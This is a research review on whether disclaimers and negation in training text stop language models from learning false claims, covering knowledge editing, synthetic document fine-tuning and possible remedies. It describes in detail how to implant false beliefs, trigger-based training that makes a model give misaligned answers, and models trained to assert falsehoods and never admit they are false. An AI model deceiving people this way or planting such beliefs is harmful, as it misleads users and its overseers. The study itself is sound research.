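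Even the example about Valerie Hobson is debatable, because spouses can have different nationalities. An edit's implications depend on which other facts stay fixed. *EVEDIT* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a gap in the usual definition of editing, and uses the term "deduction anchor" for the existing knowledge that an editor assumes stays true.

In their account, K is everything the model knew before the edit, E is the edit, and A is the anchor, a part of K. B(X) stands for everything that follows logically from X. The edit should first remove from K the set

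D = {p in K : not-p is in B(A ∪ E)},

which contains every old statement that the anchor and the edit together contradict. The new knowledge is then

K′ = B((K \ D) ∪ E),

or whatever follows from the remaining statements and the edit.

Suppose a model encodes that Darrieux's mother tongue is French and that nobody has more than one mother tongue. An edit adds that her mother tongue is English. If the anchor contains only the rule, "not French" follows from the rule and the edit, so the old answer is removed. If the anchor is empty, the edit alone doesn't contradict "French", so both languages and the rule remain, which is inconsistent. If the anchor contains everything that the edit alone doesn't contradict, it includes both "French" and the rule, which together conflict with the edit. In classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so every claim would count as true under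 the last two choices.

A language model may become less certain when its knowledge conflicts, but it doesn't start to affirm everything. In one test, researchers put statements such as "A is located near to B" in a prompt, where A and B were cities in different countries, and asked which country A was in. The models were less confident than without the statement, apparently because either city could have moved.

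Under this definition, there are two kinds of negated edit. If K already contains the claims that Darrieux's mother tongue is French and that nobody has more than one, then "not English" contradicts nothing and K stays the same. Liu and colleagues found leaks of around 80% in this case. The edit "not French" must remove the old answer without replacing it, so the correct response to "What was her mother tongue?" becomes "I don't know". ROME and MEMIT would handle this edit by making "French" more likely after "is not", which could strengthen the answer it was meant to remove.

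*EVEDIT* proposes replacing isolated facts with descriptions of events, which give clues about what else has changed. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to write such descriptions for edits from CounterFact, along with five questions about each edit. The description left at least one of the five unanswered, and the model was supposed to reply "I don't know" to any such question.

Editing LLaMA2-7B-chat with ROME or MEMIT did not make its answers more consistent with the described events, which the researchers had to split into separate facts for these methods. An automatic evaluator scored consistency from 0 to 1. For single edits, the score on answerable questions was 0.347 before editing, 0.344 after ROME and 0.342 after MEMIT. The score for naturalness fell from 0.833 to 0.655 after ROME and 0.630 after MEMIT. When the description was in the prompt instead, consistency rose to 0.739.

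The researchers' own method, Self-Edit, did better than ROME and MEMIT, with a consistency of 0.523. It has the unedited model write questions and answers about the event, using "I don't know" when the description doesn't give the answer, and then fine-tunes the model on them. But the trained model answered "I don't know" to only 32% of the unanswerable questions, and about 70% of its "I don't know" replies were to answerable ones.

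## Do training documents that call a claim false teach the model to disbelieve it?

Slocum and colleagues found that most claims they implanted with synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) held up in practical tasks and under challenge, where AlphaEdit's edits had failed.

SDF documents normally affirm the claim. A developer who wants the model to deny it could keep the documents and add a notice that their content is false. In most tests so far, models trained on documents with such notices have still affirmed the claim.

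### From one description to 40,000 documents

Later studies have mostly followed the procedure in Wang, Griffin and colleagues' *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (2025). It begins with a description of several paragraphs about a world in which the claim is true. Slocum and colleagues, for example, implanted the claim that traders unconsciously favour prices in Fibonacci ratios. Their description included a fictional researcher who discovered the effect in 2018, fictional brain scans and an analysis of 14 million trades. Such detail makes the claim more believable and can answer questions that the claim alone leaves open, such as whether an inverse cube law of gravity would change the length of a year.

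A language model then breaks the description into key facts. For each fact, it lists types of document that might mention it, such as news articles or textbooks, develops ideas for each type, and writes several documents from each idea. Finally, it criticises and revises every document. Wang and colleagues first reported that revision greatly strengthened the trained model's belief, but they corrected this in June 2025. Because of a bug, the model that wrote the first drafts had not received the description, so some drafts contradicted it. With the bug fixed, revision helped only modestly. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* recommends generating about five documents, reading them and correcting the description before generating the rest, to catch such faults early.

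Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents for each claim, at about 500 tokens per document. Producing these 20 million tokens with Claude 3.5 Haiku cost roughly $80 per claim.

Training on these documents alone makes the claim too salient. For example, a model trained on false claims about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, might mention the drug when a user asks about careers in healthcare policy. Slocum and colleagues reduced this effect in two ways. They added one ordinary web page for every synthetic document, and they put the same short tag in front of each synthetic document and masked it, so that training computed no penalty for the tag itself. For a document with the tokens x₁ to xₙ, the penalty is

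−[log P(x₁ | tag) + log P(x₂ | tag, x₁) + … + log P(xₙ | tag, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)].

The model therefore learns to produce such documents after the tag, which users never type. In other contexts, it brings up the claim less often but still affirms it when asked.

Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small set of added weights. LoRA leaves an original matrix W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two narrow matrices, B and A, so that an input x produces

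W₀x + BAx.

Suppose W₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, or 16 million weights. With a rank of 64, B is 4,000 by 64 and A is 64 by 4,000. Together they have 512,000 weights, 3.2% as many as W₀.

Slocum and colleagues normally used rank 64, but they also tried rank 1, the rank of the change ROME makes to a single matrix. After one pass through the documents, the rank-1 model believed the claims much less than the rank-64 model did, but after ten passes it believed them strongly. Low rank alone therefore doesn't explain why edits are so shallow.

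### What makes a claim take hold

Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Models usually began to affirm a claim between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or after 1 to 5 million tokens. Beyond that, more documents mainly helped with the least plausible claims. For plausible claims, it also worked to repeat far fewer distinct documents over the same number of training steps. This worked less well for one far-fetched claim, which the model affirmed in 80% of its answers to open questions with 40,000 distinct documents, but in 50% with 2,000.

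In one experiment, Slocum and colleagues started with poor documents that stated the claim vaguely, contradicted the description in places and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". They then had Claude revise the documents with a different aim each time. Removing the contradictions and stating the claim more directly each strengthened belief substantially, while making the documents more realistic mattered much less.

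Readers normally give less weight to a doubtful source, and earlier work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggests that models can learn to do the same. Slocum and colleagues, who cite that work, tested this by rewriting their finished documents so that the people and institutions in them were well known, invented or missing. The models believed the claims about equally in all three cases. Replacing technical terms with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

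This suggests that disclaimers may not work well. A notice that a document is false explicitly marks it as unreliable, but the notice can work only if such marks affect what the model learns from the rest of the text.

Slocum and colleagues also asked the untrained model to rate each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10. These ratings predicted success only weakly, and the probability that the model gave to the false answer was a better predictor. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku and three other models did worst on a group of far-fetched claims, such as that arithmetic gives different results in different places.

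Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion weights, and the larger models believed the claims at least as strongly as the smaller ones. Letting a model reason for longer before it answered made little difference to how strongly it believed them, even when the prompt told it to look for contradictions.

### Documents with a disclaimer

Slocum and colleagues then tested whether a model would still learn a claim from documents that called it false. Besides the one-sentence notice described earlier, they tried a more striking one that called the text "a fake document from Makebelievistan". A third notice, several sentences long, summarised the world the document described and pointed out which parts were false. All three weakened the model's belief in the most far-fetched claims but had little or no effect on its belief in the others.

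Slocum and colleagues had found that they could implant a claim by training a model on synthetic chats in which an assistant asserts it. This worked as well as training on documents if the model learned to predict both the user's words and the assistant's. When they put a disclaimer at the start of either the user's question or the assistant's answer, only the far-fetched claims took hold less well, as with documents.

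Even the weaker belief in far-fetched claims doesn't show that the disclaimers taught a denial, because the model already rejected these claims before training.

Before training, Llama 3.3 70B rated most of the documents as highly artificial, often nearly as artificial as versions that carried a warning, but it still learned from them. A genuine appearance therefore doesn't explain why the models failed to disbelieve the claims. After training on a claim, Llama rated the documents about that claim as more realistic than before, and in some cases more realistic than ordinary web pages.

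Teaching a model about the method in general didn't stop it from believing an implanted claim either. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of the article by Wang and colleagues, with references to the claims in their own tests removed. They then implanted a claim in the usual way, and the model believed it as strongly as models not trained on the article.

If a trained model can correctly name a false claim it recently learned, that is poor evidence that it disbelieves the claim. When Slocum and colleagues asked models trained without disclaimers which false claim they had recently learned, the models sometimes named the implanted one. They named it about as often when told that the new information was true, because the subject was salient enough to come up in either case.

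### An independent test on a smaller model

Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, credits Slocum and colleagues with first observing this effect. Penman calls it "negation neglect", the name Mayne and colleagues gave it in a May 2026 paper that was not available for this report. Penman also ran new tests on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, to provide a baseline for a remedy.

Two of the tests were long. One used about 10,000 documents claiming that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and the other used a similar number about an invented dentist in Portland. Penman took both sets from the earlier study and mixed each with an equal amount of ordinary text. The other tests were short and used new material about 24 invented novelists and 50 other invented subjects. For each subject, Penman trained a separate copy of the model for 20 steps on a single paragraph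 and its paraphrases.

In each test, one copy of the model trained on the plain documents, and another trained on the same documents with strongly worded notices that the text was false placed before and after it. The table shows the percentage of answers that treated the content as false, with Penman's 95% confidence intervals.

| Subject | Plain documents | Documents with notices |
|---|---|---|
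| Ed Sheeran | 22 ± 7 | 22 ± 3 |
| Invented dentist | 30 ± 20 | 0 ± 0 |
| 24 invented novelists | 1 ± 1 | 1 ± 1 |
| 50 other invented subjects | 7 ± 2 | 12 ± 2 |

The notices clearly helped only with the last group, and only by 5 percentage points. For the dentist, the model did worse with the notices than without them. The result for Ed Sheeran is surprising, because Slocum and colleagues found that disclaimers had some effect on far-fetched claims, and this one is extremely far-fetched for a claim about recent events. The model's smaller size or the wording of the notices might explain the difference.

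The long tests used only five questions each, so a score of 22% could come from a single question that the model usually answered correctly. Penman also scored strictly, counting an answer as accepting the claim if it added detail consistent with it, such as opening hours for the dentist's practice. A model that had never read about the dentist might also invent opening hours if the question assumed he existed.

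Training probably caused most of the leaks, though the exact rates depend on the questions and the scoring rule. The table has no scores for the untrained model, which would have settled whether training was the cause, but Penman tested the models every five steps during the long runs. The answers began close to the untrained model's neutral ones and moved towards the claim as training went on, whether or not the documents carried notices.

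The short tests produced this effect with a handful of paragraphs, whereas Slocum and colleagues needed thousands of documents. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, was ten times as high in the short tests as in the long ones. The model also had no earlier knowledge of these subjects that could contradict the text, so the notice was its only evidence that they were invented.

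### Does the model believe in other invented things too?

SDF can also make a model more credulous in general, which complicates tests on invented people. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) call this "reality drift" in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*. They trained models on synthetic documents that described an AI system with an unusual hidden behaviour, such as promoting itself, and that carried no disclaimers. The documents included companies and other things that did not exist, and the models came to treat these as real.

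The models also became more likely to treat things outside the documents as real. Nutter and colleagues measured this with prompts such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is", and compared the probabilities of the two endings. After training, Qwen3-14B's probability for "real" rose from 3% to 53% for the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, and from 1% to 55% for Harry Potter.

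A model trained on documents about an invented dentist, each carrying a notice that its content is false, may believe he is real partly because it has become worse at recognising inventions. An experimenter could test for this by asking about another invented dentist whom the documents never mention. If the model believes both are real, the documents have damaged its judgement more broadly, and its answers about the first dentist are weak evidence of how it handled the notice.

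The masked tag reduces this damage. In tests on Qwen3-14B, it lowered the average probability the model gave to fictional things being real from 51.7% to 25.7%, and from 58.8% to 27.7% for things that Nutter and colleagues had made up. But it also weakened the behaviour they wanted to teach by 12.8 points on a 100-point scale. Slocum and colleagues had found that the same tag caused little loss of belief, but they were implanting factual claims, and a tag may interfere more with learning a behaviour.

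### Learning one denial or learning to heed a label

The wording of a disclaimer might matter. In a small informal experiment, one person fine-tuned a model on documents about a single false claim and varied their introductions, which were all roughly the same length. A plain statement that the document was false had little effect. The model's belief in the claim fell significantly when the introduction attributed the text to a known fiction writer or cited a credible expert who said the claim was false.

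The experimenter's first explanation was that training data contain plenty of fiction and expert rebuttals, but few documents that begin with a flat denial of their own content. A reader objected that an experiment on one claim couldn't support this, because the model might have learned either to heed the introduction and discount what followed, or just that this particular claim was false, as it could from any other sentence. The experimenter largely agreed, and added that any mention of athletics or medals, the subject of the claim, seemed to make a significant difference.

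A new claim could show whether a model had learned to heed the label or had learned only that one claim about a medal was false. A model that heeded the label would also discount a document about cake baking that carried the same label, while the other model would believe it. An experimenter could test this by training a model on many claims, some true with no label and some false with one, and then adding documents about a new claim with the label attached.

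Slocum et al. and Penman covered many more claims, but their disclaimer tests don't settle the question either. Penman trained a fresh copy of the model for every subject, and Slocum et al. generally implanted one claim at a time, so no model could learn what the disclaimer meant from a range of examples. A failure under these conditions shows that models don't follow disclaimers by default, but it doesn't show whether they could learn to.

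Sutradhar and Roger provide some evidence that models can learn to use a different kind of label. They fine-tuned a model on documents about many false facts, with each fact stated in a special tag at the top of its documents, aiming to make the model believe any fact that appeared in the tag. The more facts they included in training, the more often the model believed facts supplied this way, and on some tests it came close to models that had each been trained on documents about a single fact. But the tagged documents affirmed the fact in the tag, whereas a notice that a claim is false contradicts the rest of its document, which may be much harder to learn.

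Few independent studies compare separate disclaimers with internal negation. Slocum and colleagues and Penman both added disclaimers to documents that still affirmed the claim in the body. Neither tested documents that deny the claim throughout, such as recipes that warn against baking cakes at 450°F. Liu and colleagues tested edits with internal negation, which often leaked, but editing differs too much from training on documents to predict how such documents would perform.

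### Training a model to pretend

Slocum and colleagues found one way to train a model on false statements without making it believe them. They used synthetic chats in which the assistant asserted the claim, and began each with a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the user's first message. In the prompt, they called the description of the false world "a FALSE set of facts" and told the model to pretend that the facts were true. After training, they removed the prompt and asked their usual questions. The model no longer affirmed the claims, including the plausible ones that models had affirmed despite every disclaimer.

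They suggest that training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. A simpler explanation, though not a complete one, is that the instruction already contained the description, so the model could predict the assistant's answers from the prompt without storing the claim in its weights. When Slocum and colleagues put a summary of the false world and an instruction to pretend at the top of ordinary documents, the model believed the claims less than it did with a plain disclaimer, but it still came to believe many of them. Only the chat version prevented this completely.

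In either case, the model had learned only to keep the claim out of its ordinary answers. If the claim were about an invented dentist, the same training might leave the model with no view on whether it is true.

The instruction also has to remain in the training text. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used a system prompt that told a model to assert a false claim and never admit it was false. The researchers then removed this prompt from the fine-tuning data. Models trained on the resulting answers asserted the false claims when asked new questions. The researchers compared them with models trained on text describing a world where the claims were true, and measured how strongly each model still represented the true fact internally.

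All the models gave the false answer, but they differed in how far the true fact still outweighed it in their internal representations. The models with the strongest internal representation of the true fact also showed the most misalignment, or behaviour that conflicts with what their developers intended. This is a correlation, and internal measures of truth have the weaknesses already described for probes. Still, it suggests that a model can affirm a claim when asked while still representing it as false.

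## Why might the affirmed claim survive its denial?

There are four main explanations for why models learn a claim from text that denies it. Training on "X is not Y" may tie X to Y despite the "not". Models may have seen too few examples of labels that change how they should treat the text that follows. They may learn a claim under a disclaimer and then use it where the disclaimer is missing. Or they may accept a claim because they already assigned it a high probability. More than one of these explanations could be true, and the evidence for each comes from different kinds of training.

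### Association between the words

A small invented model shows how a denial could strengthen the claim it denies. Suppose the odds that the model names English as Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, rather than any other language, depend on two weights:

ln(odds) = a + b × n,

where n is 1 if the prompt contains "not" and 0 if it doesn't. Before training, b is 0 and "English" has a probability of 0.04 either way, which means odds of 1 to 24. A developer trains the model on "Her mother tongue is not English" until the probability of "English" after "is not" reaches 0.90, or odds of 9 to 1. The odds have grown by a factor of 216. Both weights affect this prediction equally, so each training step raises them by the same amount, and each contributes a factor of √216, or about 14.7. After a plain "is", only a applies. The odds there are now 14.7/24 = 0.61, a probability of 0.38. "English" has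 become more than nine times as likely in the affirmative sentence, although the model never saw that sentence.

A real model has learned something about "not" before this training, so more of the change might go into b. Still, the example matches the results for the small BERT models, which often predicted the same attribute with and without "not". Edits with ROME and MEMIT share even more between the two sentences, because both sentences use the same key.

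If association helps the claim survive, a trained model should also bring up the claim's content when the user hasn't asked about it, whether or not the model affirms the claim. Slocum and colleagues tested this after training models on documents that affirmed false claims, counting any mention of the subject, true or false. Asked for help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson, for example, the model trained on claims about Relyvrio added a doctor reviewing the drug's trial results.

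This fits the earlier finding that models named the implanted claim about as often when asked for something true they had recently learned as when asked for something false. Training had made the models more likely to bring up the subject but had not taught them whether the claim was true or false.

The effect also appeared in the model's activations. Slocum and colleagues ran 2,000 samples of ordinary web text through Qwen3-1.7B before and after this training and averaged the difference in activations. They decoded this average into words, many of which concerned the implanted claim even though the web text was unrelated to it.

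However, the added web pages and masked tag almost eliminated the models' ability to name what they had learned but barely weakened their belief, so salience can't be the main reason they affirmed the claim. Association might still affect the answer to a direct question, as in the example above. It is most useful for explaining leaks from negated sentences and negated edits, where nothing in the training text affirms the claim. Documents with a disclaimer at the top repeatedly affirm it, so what needs explaining there is why the disclaimer has so little effect.

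### Too few labels that matter

A model learns what a label means from text in which the label helps it predict what comes next. Few ordinary documents are labeled false at the start and then written as if they were true, so models may have had little chance to learn how to treat them.

Language models do weigh the credibility of sources in the prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave models conflicting information from different sources and found that they consistently preferred information from the more credible sources, even when they could abstain. But the apparent credibility of the sources made no difference in the training documents that Slocum and colleagues used.

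Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model could also learn to weigh sources during training. They replaced the names of 4,000 famous people with random aliases and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is a meaningless tag and "xyz" the alias. They also trained it on questions and answers about the aliases, which stated, for example, that xyz was a queen. Definitions with one tag always agreed with these answers, and definitions with another tag never did. If a definition with the unreliable tag identified abc as Socrates, the answers about abc did not fit Socrates.

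Next, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new aliases, with no questions. The tags were the only clue to which definitions to trust. When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model relied more on the definitions with the reliable tag. The difference was small but held up over 20 runs. It wasn't because the model had learned those definitions better, since the training loss was nearly the same for both kinds.

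This is good evidence that a label can change what a model takes from a text, but the change can be incomplete. The model still absorbed some of the definitions with the unreliable tag, even though it had trained on five answers about each alias that contradicted the definition. As a result, it answered slightly worse about those aliases than about aliases with no definition. Krasheninnikov and colleagues think this probably happened because the alias and the name appeared next to each other, which is another case of association.

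When the tags were not perfectly reliable, the model could trust them too much. With tags that were right 95% of the time, it relied more on false definitions from the mostly reliable source than on true ones from the mostly unreliable source. A model that learned to heed disclaimers might similarly reject a true claim that was mislabeled as false.

Word order also mattered. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the tags made a difference only if the name came last in the definition. A model predicts each word from the words before it, so a tag after the name comes too late to affect that prediction. For the same reason, a notice at the end of a document may have less effect.

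In a side experiment, "is" and "is not" replaced the random tags, and the first round of training was skipped. The model learned the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when tested by asking directly who an alias was, but not when tested on the person's attributes, such as country. If training had only linked the alias to the name, the two kinds of statement should have worked equally well on both tests. So "not" had some effect on what the model learned, but the effect didn't extend to the person's attributes.

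To see how a tag could change learning when no question rewarded the model for heeding it, Krasheninnikov and colleagues looked at the direction in which each text would move the weights. For new definitions with the reliable tag, this direction was more similar to the one for the matching questions and answers, so a training step on such a definition would improve the answers more. With the usual word order, they could not identify which tag had come with the alias by using a linear probe on the model's activations while it processed a question. The model probably doesn't look up a label when it answers, so a disclaimer may have an effect only during training.

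These data were artificial, and the effect became noticeable only in models with about a billion weights. Sutradhar and Roger used far more realistic tagged documents. They measured how often Qwen3-8B acted on a new fact in the tag without citing the tag as its source. The rate was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

The number of documents grew with the number of facts, so this result alone doesn't show that variety was responsible. But in another test, with 40 facts, going from 1 document per fact to 500 raised the rate only from 0.21 to 0.32. A model seems to learn what a label means from many different cases rather than from repetition of a few. The disclaimer tests generally used one claim per model, so they lacked this variety.

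Unlike a disclaimer, this label agreed with its document. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 new facts, Qwen3.6-27B acted on them about 90% of the time, but it did so without citing the label in at most 20% of cases. This suggests that it had mostly learned to follow the label, which is not the same as accepting its content.

### Learning that escapes its context

A developer who adds a disclaimer wants the model to treat what follows as false, but training rewards the model for writing text that affirms the claim after the disclaimer. This would do little harm if the model affirmed the claim only after a disclaimer, but it may also do so in ordinary conversations.

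One writer on an AI safety forum has compared training on claims labelled as false with two other techniques. In the first, experimenters train a model to behave differently when a trigger, such as a password, appears in the prompt. In the second, called inoculation prompting, they ask for an unwanted behaviour during training so that the model shows less of it later, when nobody asks for it. In all three cases, the context is supposed to change what the model learns from the training text, but the model may later act as if the context had never been there. The writer points out that the comparison doesn't explain why inoculation prompting usually works fairly well while disclaimers usually don't.

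In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinarily, the model would learn both habits. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training and removed it afterwards, the model almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals.

One suggested explanation is that the model can already predict the Spanish from the instruction, so training does less to change how it answers in general. In a related test on insecure code, prompts that described the unwanted behaviour limited this general change, but a meaningless string and a similar prompt without the description did not.

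A claim may survive a disclaimer partly because the disclaimer, unlike an inoculation prompt, doesn't ask for the behaviour that follows. It gives the model no reason to expect a document that affirms the claim. After "the following is false", the model still has to learn the oven temperature, the invented experts and the text's other details. The instruction to pretend did stop the claims from taking hold, and it resembles inoculation much more closely because it described the false world and asked the model to play along.

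The account is incomplete. The longest disclaimer used by Slocum and colleagues also summarised the false world, yet it had little effect on plausible claims, so being able to predict the claim from the prompt was evidently not enough. The request to assert the claim may have mattered more. The format also mattered, since the instruction worked fully only in chats.

Whether a behaviour appears only with its trigger also depends on what else is in the training data. To create a trigger, Tan and colleagues used 6,000 examples of insecure code with a marker in the prompt and 6,000 of secure code without it. The model gave misaligned answers when the marker was present and normal ones otherwise. It could learn the difference because it had seen both cases. A set of documents that all carry the same disclaimer lacks the case without one. Slocum and colleagues mixed in ordinary web pages, which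 have no disclaimer but don't show the model how to answer questions about the claim.

Sutradhar and Roger saw a similar problem with their tag. When they trained a model only on tagged documents, the false beliefs also appeared with no tag in the prompt. The rate was 0.56 at the lowest learning rate and 0.77 at the highest, compared with 0.10 for models trained on one fact each. They therefore added training examples that paired ordinary instructions with the original model's answers. These instructions had no tag, an empty tag or a tag containing an irrelevant fact.

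In a separate comparison of three learning rates, all three produced the same level of belief with the tag after 64 steps. Without the tag, belief stayed at the untrained model's level at the lowest rate but rose at the other two. Testing only with the tag would have missed this difference. Too high a learning rate can therefore make the belief appear without the tag, even when the model has the examples it needs to learn the condition.

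### Claims the model already found likely

The probability a model assigned to a false claim beforehand was a good predictor of how well the model learned it, and disclaimers reduced this learning only for the most far-fetched claims. One possible explanation is that models use a disclaimer only when the text seems absurd.

The same pattern could appear even if a disclaimer always had the same effect. In an invented example, training on documents multiplies the odds of a claim by 100, and a disclaimer always divides the result by 3.

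| Probability before training | After plain documents | After documents with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The disclaimer halves belief in the unlikely claim but lowers belief in the likely one by only about 4 points, a drop that an experiment with a few dozen questions could easily miss. Slocum and colleagues normally used 40,000 documents per claim, many more than plausible claims needed. Their result may therefore reflect the amount of training more than how models treat disclaimers. A test with just enough documents to bring each claim to a probability of about one half would show whether the disclaimer is less effective on plausible claims.

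Prior plausibility can't explain leaks on its own. It accounts for differences between claims, but not for why text that calls a claim false would make a model more confident in it. It also fits some results poorly. Negated edits leaked about 80% of the time on CounterFact, even though models generally find its false statements unlikely. In Penman's test, notices did not weaken the claim about Ed Sheeran's Olympic medal, which should have been easy to doubt.

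A model with no earlier view of a claim might rely more on a label. Sutradhar and Roger found a hint of this with invented events dated after their model's training data ended. The model more often attributed these facts to the prompt, apparently because it had no other information about them. Penman's results for invented subjects were mixed.

### How could an experiment separate them?

An experimenter could choose several hundred claims, measure the probability the model assigns to each, and then train it on documents that all carry a disclaimer, using few enough that belief stays well below certainty. The experimenter could then change one thing at a time. The table shows the result to expect from each change if only one explanation were correct.

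| Explanation | Replace the affirmed text with sentences that deny the claim | First train on many other claims whose labels match the correct answers | Add questions on other subjects, without disclaimers, and the original model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Leaks continue | Little change | Little change |
| Too few labels that matter | Few leaks, if the model already understands "not" | Fewer leaks on new claims | Little change |
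| Learning that escapes its context | Few leaks, because no affirmed text remains to escape | Fewer leaks, if the training includes unlabelled cases | Fewer leaks |
| Prior plausibility | Leaks mainly on likely claims | Leaks mainly on likely claims | Leaks mainly on likely claims |

The second change is the least useful for telling the explanations apart, because training on many labelled claims both teaches a model what a label means and gives it practice at behaving differently with and without one. An experimenter could vary the number of labelled claims and the share of unlabelled text independently to find out which matters.

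Several existing results are ambiguous for similar reasons. The instruction to pretend may have worked because the claim stayed in its context. It may also have worked because models need precedents, and chat models have trained on many system prompts that govern the conversation after them but few documents that include a notice that their content is false. A need for precedents would explain why the same kind of instruction worked less well at the top of a document. An experiment by Tan and colleagues is similarly ambiguous. They taught a model that "You are Alice" goes with capital letters and "You are Bob" with Spanish. Prompts that relied on such a link worked as inoculation only after the model had learned it, so a prompt has to mean something to the model before it can confine a claim to its context.

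Measurements inside the model could help distinguish lack of precedent from failed conditioning. Sutradhar and Roger used the Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle layers into the words they make more likely, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". In the original Qwen3-8B, these words appeared more often when the prompt contained a false fact than when it contained none. In the model trained on tagged documents, they appeared no more often when the tag contained a false fact than when it contained a true one.

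An experimenter could take the same reading while a model processes a plausible false claim, with and without a disclaimer above it. If the two readings matched, the model would apparently not be applying the disclaimer to the claim. If words related to falsehood appeared more often in the reading with the disclaimer, and the model still affirmed the claim after training, it would have understood the disclaimer and learned the claim anyway.

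## Which training methods make a denial hold, and at what cost?

The explanations for leaks suggest different remedies. If training on a negated sentence makes the model associate the words in it, a developer can penalise those words or leave them out of training. If the problem is text that affirms the claim under a disclaimer, the developer can rewrite the text. The table lists the main options, using the false claim that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English as an example. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks, because few researchers have tried these methods on denied claims.

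| Method | Example | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Internal negation | "Her mother tongue was not English" | Negated edits, which often leaked |
| True alternative | "Her mother tongue was French" | Documents that replaced one claim with another |
| Denying answers | "No" in reply to "Was her mother tongue English?" | Chats and answers that asserted false claims |
| Preference training | The answer "No" ranked above "Yes" | Nothing close |
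| Unlikelihood training | A penalty on the word "English" | BERT on sentences containing "not" |
| Loss masking | "Some say it was English, which is wrong", with no training on the word "English" | Toxic text and the names of invented authors |
| Correction in the prompt | A note that her mother tongue was not English | Prompts that asserted false claims |

### Denying the claim throughout the text

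A developer could use internal negation by generating thousands of recipes, textbook passages and forum posts that warn against baking cakes at 450°F, but no one seems to have independently tested such documents. The leaks after negated edits are a bad sign, though they don't reliably predict the results of training on documents.

In experiments with affirmed claims, Slocum and colleagues found that their usual documents worked better than an equal number of tokens of plain explanatory text stating the same claim. If this also holds for denials, a denial should appear in many kinds of text rather than in thousands of copies of one sentence.

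The wording of the denials probably needs to vary too. Yoon and colleagues found that "not" shifts Gemma 3 12B's activations at the end of a question in much the same direction, whatever the question is about. When they subtracted this shift in cases where the model had correctly avoided the original answer, the model went back to that answer up to 48.6% of the time. A question such as "What was her mother tongue?" doesn't contain "not", so it wouldn't normally produce the shift, and a denial learned only from sentences with "not" might have little effect on the model's answer. This is a conjecture, but a developer could guard against the problem by including sentences without "not", such as "She grew up without a word of English".

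### Stating the true answer

A developer who knows the right answer can train the model on that instead. Slocum and colleagues' experiments show how well this can work, although they used it to replace truths with falsehoods. After training on the documents about cakes, for example, Qwen3-32B wrote in its reasoning that 350°F was common advice but still gave 450°F as its answer. When a second model argued for the truth, the trained models often tried to persuade it with details from the invented descriptions.

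A model can learn to deny a claim by training on documents that affirm a conflicting one. A true conflicting claim may be easier to teach than a false one, because it fits better with what the model learned elsewhere.

The method works only if there is a true claim to replace the false one and if the two can't both be true. For an invented dentist in Portland, the true alternative is that he doesn't exist, which is a bare denial again.

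Developers also have to decide whether to mention the false claim at all. "French" leaves out the false answer, while "French, not English" explicitly denies it but puts it next to her name. Developers could easily compare the two by training one copy of a model on each, but no one seems to have published such a comparison.

### Answers that deny the claim

Another option is to train a model on questions about the claim, with answers that deny it. These question-answer pairs are closer to actual use than documents are, and they resemble the training that taught BERT to label negated sentences correctly.

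Developers usually train only on the assistant's side of a chat. Slocum and colleagues found that this produced weaker belief in false claims than training on both sides did. With denials, though, training on both sides would also teach the model to write the user's question, such as "Was her mother tongue English?", which contains the claim and could make it more salient.

Training on answers can also leave a model inconsistent. *Knowingly Wrong* fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to questions about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and sports. The model then wrote similarly wrong answers to new questions, but when choosing between a right and a wrong option, it still gave the right one a higher probability. A model trained to write "No, it wasn't English" could likewise still favour "English" in a multiple-choice test.

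### Preferring the denial to the affirmation

In preference training, the developer gives the model two answers to the same question and marks one as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common version, compares the model with a copy from before the training. If P is the current probability of an answer and P₀ its original probability, the penalty for one pair is

−log σ(β[log(P(denial)/P₀(denial)) − log(P(affirmation)/P₀(affirmation))]),

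where σ is the same function as in the truth probes and β sets how strongly the training responds to the difference. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, this directly penalises the affirmation.

But the penalty depends only on the difference between the two changes. Suppose a model gives the denial a probability of 0.20 and the affirmation 0.40, and training lowers these to 0.10 and 0.01. The denial is now half as likely and the affirmation is 40 times less likely, so the difference inside the brackets is ln(0.5/0.025) = ln 20. With β set to 1, the penalty falls from 0.69 to 0.05. That is a large improvement by this measure, even though the denial is less likely than before and the model gives some other answer 89% of the time.

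No one seems to have independently tested DPO on denied claims. The closest result comes from Yoon and colleagues' confidence-based method, which damaged general abilities less than standard fine-tuning did. But that method taught the model to handle "not" in questions, rather than to reject a particular claim.

### Unlikelihood training

Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of a chosen word. If the model gives the word a probability of p, the penalty is

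−log(1 − p).

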